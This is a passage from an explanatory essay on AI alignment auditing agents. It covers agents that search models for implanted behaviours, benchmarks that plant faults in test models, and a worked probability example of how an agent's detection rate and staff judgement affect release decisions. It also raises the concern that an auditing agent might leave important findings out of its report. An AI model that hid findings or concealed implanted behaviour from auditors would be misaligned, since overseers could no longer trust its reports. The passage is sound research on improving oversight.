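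AI agents also seem to need shorter explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of tools that read a model's internals was too long and noisy for their agent to use, so they filtered it in several stages. This gives some support for shortening explanations, but it comes from experience building the tools, not from a controlled comparison of lengths. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is no longer current, and a stronger model might get more out of the same output.

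### What people still have to understand

Agents are already part of real audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that Anthropic developed for its assessment of Claude 4. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. If agents do the searching, an overseer may no longer need to understand a circuit or read descriptions of activations. But someone still has to decide which unusual behaviours matter and whether the evidence for them is good enough.

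The language case suggests how this could work. The researchers started with a very large amount of text about the model's activations and ended with a one-sentence claim that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers. This short explanation was valuable because anyone responsible for the model could understand it and check it against the data.

A person who sees only the final sentence still depends on the agent to report everything important, and people are bad at noticing omissions. Companies can roughly estimate how much an agent misses by testing it on models with planted faults, as AuditBench does.

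The value of an agent's findings also depends on how well people judge them. In the earlier invented example, one model in ten is defective, and the company should release a model only if the chance of a defect is below about 4.8%. Suppose an agent finds 58% of the defects, and staff accept every correct finding and reject every false one. A model that passes the audit then has a 4.5% chance of being defective, so the company can release it. If the agent finds only 35.5% of the defects, the chance is 6.7%, and the company should hold the model back even though it passed. Now suppose the agent finds 58%, but staff dismiss one in ten of its correct findings because they misunderstand them. The chance of a defect in a model that passes rises to 5.0%, and the company is again better off holding back every model.
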